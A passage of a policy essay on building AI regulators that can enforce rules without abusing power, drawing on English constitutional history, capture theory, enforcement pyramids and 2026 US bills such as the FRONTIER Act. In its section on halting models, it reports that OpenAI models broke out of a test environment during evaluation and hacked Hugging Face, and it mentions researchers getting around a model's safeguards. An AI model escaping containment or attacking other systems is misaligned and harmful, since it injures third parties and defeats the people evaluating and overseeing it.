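# Designing AI Oversight Bodies Strong Enough to Enforce Yet Constrained from Abuse

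## Why a regulator strong enough to enforce can also abuse its power

An AI oversight body is a public or publicly backed organisation with power over the companies that develop artificial intelligence. Its job is to make those companies do things they might otherwise skip or postpone, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting an accident or holding back a release. To do that, it needs powers that can hurt a company, such as the power to fine it, refuse it permission or order it to stop work. An official could use the same powers to punish a company for its owner's politics or to remove a friend's competitors.

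Markets need a government strong enough to protect property, but a government that strong can also take property for itself. The political scientist Barry Weingast built an account of economic development on this dilemma in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995). His answer was limited government, meaning political institutions that credibly commit the state to honouring people's rights. Much the same dilemma applies to AI, because an agency with the power to halt a reckless training run could also use it to halt a careful one.

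The risk of abuse differs among three kinds of oversight body. A national regulator works under one country's law, sets rules for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) and punishes those that break them. The obvious danger is that the government of the day will misuse these powers. A compute licensing authority requires companies to get permission before they use more than a set amount of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. One refusal can end a project, which makes the authority effective but also gives others a reason to seize control of it. An international agency draws its powers from an agreement among states and may set standards or send inspectors across borders. It has to withstand pressure from both companies and its most powerful member states.

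### Promises a ruler cannot easily break

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because whoever made it can't break it or would be worse off for doing so. Governments find such promises hard to make because of what economists call time inconsistency, which means that the policy that was best to announce is no longer best to carry out once others have relied on it. Central bankers' promises about inflation are the textbook case. In AI, suppose a regulator announces that no company will suffer for reporting a near-accident. If a scandal later breaks and the public wants someone punished, the reports are the easiest evidence to use. Even if the regulator was sincere when it made the promise, it now has a reason to break it, and a company that expects this won't report near-accidents in the first place.

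*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines the same problem for a king who borrows money. A king who wants another loan next year has a reason to repay this year's, and in ordinary times that concern for reputation may be enough. But a king at war who could lose the throne by spring puts little value on loans he might raise in five years, so he is more tempted to keep the lenders' money. Concern for reputation therefore fails when lenders most need it. North and Weingast concluded that institutions had to cover those cases by taking the decision out of the king's sole control, and that the bargain had to be self-enforcing, meaning that each of the main parties must still have an incentive to keep it after striking it. By the same reasoning, a regulator's good conduct in quiet years gives companies little assurance about how it will behave in a national emergency or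 after a change of government.

In *Can an Omnipotent Government Make a Rock Bigger Than It Can Lift?*, published in Cato Unbound, the political scientist Michael Munger used the story of Ulysses to show how odd such a bargain is. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. For this to work, he must give up the crew's obedience, and they must trust that he will not punish them afterwards for disobeying. In Munger's version, Ulysses breaks the ropes, and two of his strongest men put him in chains. The limit holds because other people are able and willing to enforce it.

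*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, examines the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic published to guide the behaviour of its model, Claude. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it, so the essay treats it as the policy of a well-meaning monarch. As a first step towards a firmer constraint, the essay proposes an outside board of five to seven members, which could have authority to delay any release by 90 days. Such a board would check the company, but the essay gives much less attention to what would stop the board from delaying a company whose owners its members disliked. A regulator's own guidelines on restraint have the same weakness as Anthropic's document if the regulator can withdraw them at will.

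### England after 1688

For much of the seventeenth century, England's Stuart kings spent more than their regular income and covered the gap in ways that made property insecure. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent interest. A year later he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

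North and Weingast also describe the Crown turning lawful powers to new purposes, which is closer to what a modern regulator might do. The Crown used patents, which were meant to encourage invention, to sell monopolies in established trades such as soap and starch. The king could exempt a named person from a law, and he sold these exemptions, often while threatening to enforce regulations that had gone unenforced for years. Judges served at the king's pleasure, and the Crown dismissed two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against it.

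The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary, on terms that Parliament largely wrote. Parliament secured its exclusive right to raise new taxes and soon gained, for the first time, the right to audit how the Crown spent the money. The king could no longer make rules by proclamation and enforce them in his own special courts, nor could he summon or dismiss Parliament on his own. Removing a judge now required a criminal conviction or a vote of both Houses.

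Lenders then advanced sums that no earlier English king had been able to raise. Government debt stood at about £1 million in 1688, or 2 to 3 per cent of national income. By 1697, after nine years of revolution and war with France, it was nearly £17 million, around 40 per cent. The first long-term loans, in the early 1690s, cost the government 14 per cent a year. By the end of the decade it paid 6 to 8 per cent, and by the 1730s, 3 per cent. North and Weingast read this growth in borrowing at falling interest rates as a sign that lenders had come to regard the state as a safer debtor, now that the king could no longer default when it suited him. On their reading, the loans gave him an army and paid for a war that England could not otherwise have fought.

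Parliament could have plundered as the king had, since its members' motives were no better than his. North and Weingast give several reasons why it did not. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorise it, and the courts were independent of both. Anyone who wanted a private favour at public expense therefore needed the cooperation of all three. The old royal system for controlling trade was also gone, and many interests were ready to oppose rebuilding it.

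### What the historians dispute

Later research has weakened the interest-rate evidence. The economic historian Gregory Clark found in 1996 that the Revolution had no significant effect on the return to capital, as Sussman (2022) recounts in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that the government's own borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and moved in step with Dutch rates. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

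Sussman later added the years before the Revolution, using the loan accounts of the Corporation of London, the city's governing body. London interest rates fell by about 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, in parallel with Amsterdam's, and briefly reached 4 per cent around 1680. So private credit was already getting cheaper under the Stuarts. The dates also count against larger claims that 1688 was the source of English prosperity. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) put the start of sustained productivity growth almost a century earlier.

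The best defence of the original thesis looks at how much the Crown could borrow rather than at what interest rate. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, points out that when lenders charge a king they don't trust more interest, they increase what he gains by defaulting. They protect themselves better by lending less and for shorter periods. If they do, new trust will lead mainly to bigger and longer loans. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but it had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715. Tax receipts, which had declined gradually between 1665 and 1685, had tripled by 1700. War explains part of this, but probably not all of it, because in 1699 and 1700, after the war had ended, Parliament still authorised loans worth 46 per cent of the Crown's annual income, compared with about 5 per cent under the last two Stuart kings.

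Cox also disagrees about which limit did the work. North and Weingast stressed Parliament's ability to block a default. Cox replies that when the taxes set aside for a loan run short, nobody can veto default, because either side brings it about by refusing new taxes. What Parliament gained was control over whether the Crown could borrow in the first place, together with a short financial leash. Cox measured the leash. If a king has a permanent income *P* and a further income *T* that Parliament can end in *n* years, and he discounts the future at a rate *r*, then the present value of Parliament's threat, as a share of his total income, is

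T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T).

With *r* at 10 per cent, the share comes to about 7 per cent for James II and 69 per cent for William and Mary. Parliament seldom had to carry out its threat to cut off money. Doing so with troops in the field could lose a war, so Parliament learned to use the threat to force out ministers whose advice it disliked. This punishment was far less damaging and therefore more believable.

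Another objection is that people's trust in good rules may depend on who operates them. Stasavage (2015), in *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, observes that between 1688 and 1715 the government's borrowing costs closely followed the size of the Tory group in the House of Commons. The Whigs included the London merchants who bought government debt, while the Tories were mostly landowners, who paid the land tax that serviced it. The constitution was broadly the same under either majority, yet lenders worried more when the Tories were ahead. The correlation does not prove cause, as Stasavage says, but it supports the objection. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) goes further and attributes the whole settlement to structural change, above all the rise of landowners who did not depend on royal favour, rather than to clever design.

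The evidence supports a claim that is narrower than the textbook story but still useful. After 1688 the English state could borrow far more, for far longer, and the limits on the Crown are a large part of the best available explanation. Cheap credit took decades to follow, however. The evidence also comes from one country at one moment, when the king, the tax system and the foreign policy all changed together, so nobody can isolate the effect of a single clause. Stasavage found that a limit on power reassures people to the extent that somebody with an interest in upholding it also has the means to do so. This is probably the most uncomfortable finding for someone drafting a statute today, because a drafter can supply the means much more easily than the interest.

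### Weakness, capture and political misuse

An oversight body can fail because it lacks the powers, staff or will to make a company comply. It can also fail through capture, when it comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the state can give them things they want, such as barriers against new competitors. Firms do the lobbying because each has a great deal at stake, while each member of the public has very little. In AI, capture would probably take the form of a licence with conditions that three or four large developers can afford to meet and a newcomer cannot.

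Political misuse means officials using a regulator's powers to reward, punish or control for reasons outside its legal purpose. The Stuart patents fit this definition. *The paradox of power* (Mechanick, 2026) cites President Trump's threats against the federal funding and contracts of universities and law firms as a recent American case. Capture and misuse can look alike from outside, since refusing a licence to a newcomer might please established companies or a minister with a grudge. But they call for different remedies, and those remedies conflict with each other.

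Giving a weak regulator more discretion over whether and how to act, and letting its orders take effect at once, makes it stronger but also makes selective punishment easier. A designer can guard against this by making the regulator independent of ministers and giving companies hearings and appeals. But a company with a large legal budget can use every hearing to delay enforcement, and ministers who cannot interfere also cannot step in when the regulator grows too friendly with the industry. The designer might address that risk by barring staff who have worked for AI companies and tightening ministerial control, but the regulator would then lose many of the people who understand the models, and ministers could more easily use it to punish companies they dislike.

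Stasavage's longer history shows that solving the commitment problem can have a serious drawback. Among European city-states between 1250 and 1750, governments paid roughly 4.7 percentage points less interest when merchants, the main buyers of city debt, held more than half the seats on the governing council. In eleven European countries between 1789 and 1913, making ministers answerable to parliament was associated with lower borrowing costs only where fewer than half of adult men could vote. Creditors believed the promise to repay because they, or people like them, controlled the decision and taxpayers had little voice in it. This arrangement was very close to capture. An AI regulator would reassure developers in the same way if they chose its board.

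Dividing a regulator's power among several holders protects better against political misuse than against capture by the companies it regulates, and it may make capture easier. Munger's essay describes a nuclear weapon that fires only when three people, answering to different authorities, each turn a key. The weapon loses none of its force, but no one person can use it. An order to shut down a company's largest model could work the same way. Separate keys, however, guard only against action. North and Weingast's three-way consent made favours such as monopolies harder to obtain because the state had to act to grant them. The favour a regulated company most often wants is inaction, which it can get from a single friendly keyholder.

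### What limits on the regulator can buy

The English case suggests that limits on power can help the institution they constrain, as well as protect the public from abuse. The Crown needed money that lenders could hide or withhold, and an AI regulator similarly needs information, most of which is held by the companies. A statute can require them to file reports, but it is harder to compel disclosure of a doubtful test result that an engineer decides not to write up, or an early warning that nobody was strictly obliged to give.

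Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has found a worrying behaviour in one of its models. Telling the regulator candidly is worth 10 to the developer, perhaps because the regulator's experts will help fix the fault before it causes an accident. The developer loses 100 if someone uses the information against it, by leaking it to a rival or using it as a pretext for political punishment. Staying silent is worth 0. If the developer estimates the chance of misuse as *p*, the expected value of candour is 10 − 100*p*, so the developer expects to gain from it only when *p* is below 10 per cent.

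If the developer estimates a 20 per cent chance that the regulator will misuse the information, it expects to lose 10 by speaking and says nothing. If limits on the regulator, such as a ban on passing the information to other agencies or a court that can throw out a case built on it, bring the estimate down to 5 per cent, the developer expects to gain 5 and reports. The regulator gives up some freedom but learns about a dangerous model it would otherwise have missed. Because the decision depends on the developer's estimate, an honest regulator gets no benefit from its honesty until outsiders can see why it would stay honest.

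Mechanick reports a real case with the same structure, from the office that awarded US government grants to chip manufacturers under the CHIPS programme. Its contracts left the administration of awards to the government's discretion, which made some applicants very uneasy. They wanted courts to hold the government to the reasonableness standard usual in commercial agreements, but the office's lawyers concluded that they had no authority to promise this. The office's inability to limit its own discretion hindered it even though it was offering applicants money.

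Limits on a regulator's power will not persuade a developer to disclose information that would hurt it even under a perfectly honest regulator, such as a test result that reveals a breach of the law. Getting that information takes inspections and a penalty for concealment. If, again with invented numbers, the developer in the example now faces an expected penalty of 20 for staying silent, speaking is better by 30 − 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of misuse, and it will tolerate a chance of up to 30 per cent. The penalty therefore makes the developer willing to speak with fewer limits on the regulator. But a regulator with power to impose heavy penalties can also do more damage if it falls into the wrong hands. If the new power raises the loss from misuse from 100 to 400, the tolerable chance drops to 30/400, or 7.5 per cent, and the developer needs more reassurance than it did with no penalty.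 That result depends on the figure of 400. If the courts confine the penalty strictly to concealment, it might add very little to the loss, and the threshold would then stay close to 30 per cent.

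## Choosing the enforcement powers

A penalty for concealment is one of several powers a legislature could give an oversight body. In rough order of force, its officials might demand information from a developer, test a model before release, order the company to correct a fault, fine it, block a release, require a licence, or halt a model already in use. The stronger powers can prevent harms that the milder ones would not, but they also give a dishonest official more ways to threaten developers.

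The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains some version of most of these powers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its duties grow heavier with a company's size. The top tier covers developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Scott Franklin, a sponsor, described the target as "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

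### Information and testing

A regulator can't act on a danger it doesn't know about. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model or having its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stolen. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Larger developers would also report, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from the models they use internally. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon.

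The bill makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for reading the reports. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates this official's office in one line of its definitions. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that employees who report a danger get no protection from retaliation.

An official could misuse the power by sending a disfavoured company excessive requests or passing its secrets to a rival. The bill restricts the incident and risk reports to staff who need to see them. But it requires large, privately held developers to name everyone who has owned at least 5 per cent of the company in the past five years. That list would help an official who wanted to punish a company for its owners' politics.

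Testing before release can catch dangers that the developer missed or played down. A bill by Senator Mark Warner, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers to give a model's weights to the National Security Agency (NSA) at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could not stop the release, and its director would only share guidance to inform voluntary fixes. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes this arrangement as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

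Reliable testing methods are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a blueprint for federal rules and concludes that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Testing also gives the government access to a developer's most valuable property. An intelligence agency might have its own uses for a model's weaknesses, or for the model itself.

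Legislators also have to decide which models the law covers. The bill text from Sen. Warner's office (2026) covers any model that performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets thresholds in computing operations. A capability test can cover a small but dangerous model, but it gives officials more discretion over whom to regulate. A compute threshold leaves them less, and the FRONTIER Act limits their discretion further by letting the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but never lower them. This protects small companies from a hostile regulator, but if someone learned to build a dangerous model with less compute, the regulator could not lower the threshold to cover it. The think tank CSIS observes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

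### Corrections and fines

An order to correct a fault deals with one problem without taking the product off the market. Officials might tell a company to tighten security around its model weights or switch off a feature. To write a useful order, they have to know what would fix the fault, and often only the company's engineers know. Loosely worded orders are easier to abuse. Officials could use an order to reduce "harmful output", for example, to make a chatbot describe a president more favorably.

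Fines suit duties that are easy to check, such as filing a report on time. They can change what a company does next, but they can't undo an accident, and they require proof that somebody broke a rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million, with each day counting as a new violation. A company with dozens of duties could owe large fines for paperwork lapses, so an official would have many chances to pursue one developer and ignore the same lapse in another.

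A flat daily fine also burdens some companies far more than others. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI can enter the bill's middle tier with just over $50 million in revenue over three years. A fine of $1 million a day would use up that three-year revenue in under two months. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might hardly notice the same fine.

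### Stopping a release or a running model

The power to block a release matters most when the harm would be irreversible. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. The regulator therefore needs to learn about the model early enough to act before release, and to decide quickly. Even a few weeks' delay can cost a company its market, so an official could hold up a release to help a friend at a competing company and pass it off as caution.

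A power over releases does not cover what happens before a release. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident happened during an internal evaluation, and one of the models was unreleased, so blocking its release would have made no difference.

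Governments may also stop a model without a law written for that purpose. In June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

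Licensing requires a company to show why it should go ahead, rather than requiring the regulator to find a reason to stop it. This can prevent harm from a developer whose plans nobody outside has examined, but it requires published standards and enough staff to apply them on time. It is also easy to misuse quietly, because an official can hurt a company by leaving its application unanswered. The FRONTIER Act stops short of licensing. It would require a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before building or running a frontier model, but it gives the Under Secretary no general power to turn a company away.

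The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to a licensing system. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and those that refused could not deploy their models.

Halting a running model is the only one of these powers that can end a harm already under way. It works only if the model has a working off switch and the regulator knows where the copies are. It also hurts every customer who relies on the model, so it is the most dangerous threat if officials abuse their powers. Roll Call describes a bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. A DHS agency would decide which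 companies, models and incidents the law covers, so much of its reach would depend on rules that don't exist yet.

The FRONTIER Act gives the equivalent power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, for up to 45 days. A final order would need written reasons and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Orders would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid an order by making a few changes to the model and renaming it.

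### Why mild steps need severe ones behind them

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, is the standard account of how such powers fit together. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator advises and persuades, and most cases end there. A company that doesn't respond gets a warning, then a fine, then perhaps a prosecution, and at the top it loses its licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Persuasion works because both sides know the regulator can escalate.

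The sanctions in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as those at the top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault would cost a developer $20 million to fix, while a halt would cost it $4 billion. If a halt is the regulator's only sanction, the developer may doubt that officials would shut down a product with millions of users over one fault. If it puts the chance of a halt at 0.1 per cent, its expected loss is $4 million, so it leaves the fault alone. If the regulator can also impose a $100 million fine, and the developer puts the chance of that at 50 per cent, the expected loss is $50 million and fixing the fault is cheaper. By Cox's account, the English Parliament learned a similar lesson after 1688, when its threat to force out a minister was more believable than its threat to cut off money for an army.

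By this standard, the FRONTIER Act's intermediate powers are weak. Each very large developer would hire a licensed private evaluator to assess it at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the evaluator another seven to judge whether that was enough. But the section does not itself oblige the developer to carry out the recommendations, though the Under Secretary could write such a duty into the regulations. Without that duty, a developer could file every document on time, ignore the advice and face nothing stronger until the danger was "imminent" enough for an emergency order.

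The EU's AI Act has more intermediate steps. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for documents, evaluate the model itself and open a "structured dialogue". If the provider promises to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

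Working up the pyramid takes time, which is a serious drawback where one failure could be disastrous. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that a regulator facing a potentially catastrophic risk may have to go straight to the top. An AI regulator therefore needs to be able to skip steps, but the law should specify when, so that officials can't use this power whenever they want to punish an enemy.

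Regular, friendly contact with a company can also lead to capture. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to bring cases themselves. In the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general come closest to this role. Those who opt in would receive reports and could sue for fines. But if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. An administration friendly to a company might file a weak case, settle it cheaply and leave the states with little to pursue.

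### Who would hold which power

American proposals differ widely on who should act and how much they must prove first. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

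Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require evaluators to have a licence. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Requiring the government to go to court first is a strong protection against political misuse, and the delay does the least harm when the model is still contained and the public can safely wait. The requirement makes much less sense for a model that is already attacking other companies' systems.

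The only arrangement the White House and the companies have agreed on is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, the accord is the base of an enforcement pyramid with no sanctions above it. A company that broke its promise would have little to fear unless officials used another law, as they did with export controls in June.

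| Proposal or law | Who would act | Main powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Department, licensed evaluators, federal and state attorneys general | Reports, audits and assessments; fines of up to $1 million a day; emergency orders, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying them | Introduced July 2026 and sent to two House committees; Trahan proposed revisions in November |
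| Lieu–Moran shutdown bill | Department of Homeland Security | Shutdown orders; fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order | Introduced July 2026 |
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | National Security Agency | Access to weights 21 days before release; fines of at least $100,000 a day | Introduced July 2026 |
| AI Safety Board bill | A new AI Safety Board | 45-day access to models | Cruz blocked it |
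| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Compulsory testing; no deployment without taking part; fines of at least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Federal government | Duty to design against catastrophic risk; power to block a release | In negotiation, with no published text by mid-September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal government, through a court | Blocking a model after proving an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked October 2026; Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws |
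| White House accord | The companies, with a planned ten-person board | Voluntary controls and audits | Signed September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Information, evaluation, corrections, restriction or recall; fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Law; Commission enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would all override some state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California, New York and Illinois as states whose safety statutes the FRONTIER Act targets. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than several, but a company seeking leniency would have fewer officials to win over. If the federal regulator did nothing, the states could not impose new reporting or auditing duties of their own.

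### What a fine can deter

The European fine looks enormous until one compares it with what a large developer earns. Take a company with $50 billion in annual revenue that is thinking of skipping a required safety step to release a model a month early. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of revenue, or $1.5 billion. If the company sees a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected fine is

0.20 × $1.5 billion = $300 million.

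Its monthly revenue is about $4.2 billion, roughly fourteen times as much. Even a company certain to pay the maximum would lose less than five weeks of revenue.

The comparison exaggerates the temptation, because revenue isn't profit and the company would have earned much of that month's income anyway. If the early release did bring in an extra $4.2 billion, the expected fine would cancel the gain at a profit margin of about 7 per cent. At a margin of 30 per cent, the company would gain $1.25 billion, and to cancel that the regulator would need either a fine of $6.25 billion or an 83 per cent chance of catching it. A developer that loses money on each sale might gain nothing at first. But a month's lead could win customers who stay for years, which would be worth far more than one month's profit.

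The calculation also leaves out other sanctions. A company caught cheating might lose government contracts or face lawsuits from people it harmed. One House Democrat has proposed a draft that would make it easier to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A 3 per cent fine might therefore still work, but the calculation shows that a regulator would be unwise to rely on the fine alone, and that raising the chance of detection from 20 to 60 per cent would deter as much as tripling the maximum fine.

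American daily fines grow slowly by comparison. A single continuing violation at $1 million a day would take 1,500 days, or just over four years, to reach $1.5 billion. Even the $10 million a day for disobeying a FRONTIER Act emergency order is only about 7 per cent of this company's daily revenue, so the company might choose to pay the fine and keep disobeying. The order gets its force from two other provisions. A court must issue an injunction against a violator when the Attorney General asks for one and proves the violation, and anyone who wilfully breaks the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

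Orders may matter more than fines against the worst dangers. A fine comes after the harm, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt any company, so the threat of a larger fine adds little deterrence. An order can prevent the harm, but only if officials learn of the danger in time.

The same arithmetic shows why the power to give orders needs tighter limits. If all of the company's revenue depended on the halted model, a provisional order lasting the full 45 days would cost it about $6.2 billion, four times the maximum European fine. No court could review the order during that period, with a narrow exception for constitutional claims. The bill forbids every other federal official, including the President, from using any other route to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But if an official gave a different reason, such as a supposed trade violation, the ban would apply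 only if the company could show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

### Whether to build knowledge before force

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock) argues that governments should build the capacity to gather information before they take on coercive powers. One reason to agree is that information powers do less damage if misused. Another is that legislators don't yet know which rules they will need. For example, the FRONTIER Act was already drafted when the Hugging Face attack came to light. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor, was pressing to add language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

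The shortage of expertise is another reason to withhold the power to halt models until a regulator has people able to test them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, notes that an independent private market for checking AI systems does not yet exist. It wants the government to do the checking itself at first and hand the work over gradually as approved private evaluators become available. Without anyone able to test models, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's word or its own guesses, and either would be a poor basis for shutting down a major product.

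However, powers granted after a disaster may come too late to prevent it. Congress is slow even when it is alarmed. On 16 September 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). As of the next day, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Delay can also make misuse more likely. In a crisis, a government without a suitable power will use an unsuitable one, as the June export controls showed, and legislators who draft a new power in a panic will probably spend less time on its limits.

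It seems better to enact both kinds of power at once but tie the regulator's use of force to how much it knows. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, comes close to doing the reverse. Emergency orders would have no waiting period, but the reporting channel could take 180 days to set up, and very large developers would have a year to hire an evaluator after the first one with room for clients got its licence. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding only if the department had already published methods that applied to the case, so a Secretary who published no methods could halt a model without an assessment. Congress could keep the 45-day provisional order available from the first day, for real emergencies, and withhold the renewable 90-day order until the department had published its methods and hired people who could apply them.

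## How far to shield the body from elected politicians: the record of central banks

The FRONTIER Act would give the power to halt a model to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the President can dismiss at any time. Congress could instead give it to independent officials, whose day-to-day decisions no politician can direct. Their independence might stop a president from using the regulator to punish a critic's company or protect a friend's, but voters would also lose most of their control over those officials.

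Central banks have the longest record with this choice. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* reports that none of 72 central banks had strong legal independence in the 1980s, and 28 of 96 did by 2003. Economists had persuaded governments that they could not trust themselves to keep their promises about inflation.

### Why a well-meaning government produces too much inflation

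The argument starts from time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. People build anyway, because they foresee that once the houses are there, dams will be the sensible policy and the government will pay for them.

*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon 1983, reprinted 2019) applies this to inflation. If prices rise faster than people expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper for a while and firms hire more. A government that wants more jobs is therefore tempted to create surprise inflation.

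In the usual textbook version, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and *x* is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Only a surprise moves output:

x = b(π − πᵉ).

The government would like zero inflation and output *k* per cent above normal. Its loss, which measures how far the result falls short of what it wants, is

L = ½π² + ½λ(x − k)²,

where λ is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. Take λ = 0.5, *b* = 1 and *k* = 4.

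Suppose the government promises zero inflation and everybody believes it. If it keeps the promise, output stays at its normal level and the loss is 4. If it breaks the promise, its best choice is 1.33 per cent inflation, which raises output to 1.33 per cent above normal and lowers the loss to about 2.67, so it breaks the promise. Next time people expect 1.33 per cent, and the government's best choice rises to 1.78 per cent. Once they expect 1.78 per cent, it rises to 1.93 per cent.

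The climb ends where the government no longer gains by surprising anyone. For any given expectation, its best choice satisfies

π = λb(k − x).

Once people expect the inflation they get, *x* is zero, so inflation settles at λ*bk*, which here is 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 per cent. Output is back at its normal level and the loss is 6. If the government had been unable to break its word, the loss would have been 4.

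A government that cares about its reputation may refrain from creating surprise inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found that reputation can partly replace a formal rule, but works less well the more heavily the policymaker discounts the future. Reputation is therefore a weaker restraint on a president eight months from an election, as it was on North and Weingast's king at war.

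### The price of a stricter banker

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker's λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, and nobody can overrule the banker, inflation settles at 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4 per cent. Average output is no lower, because the higher inflation had not raised it.

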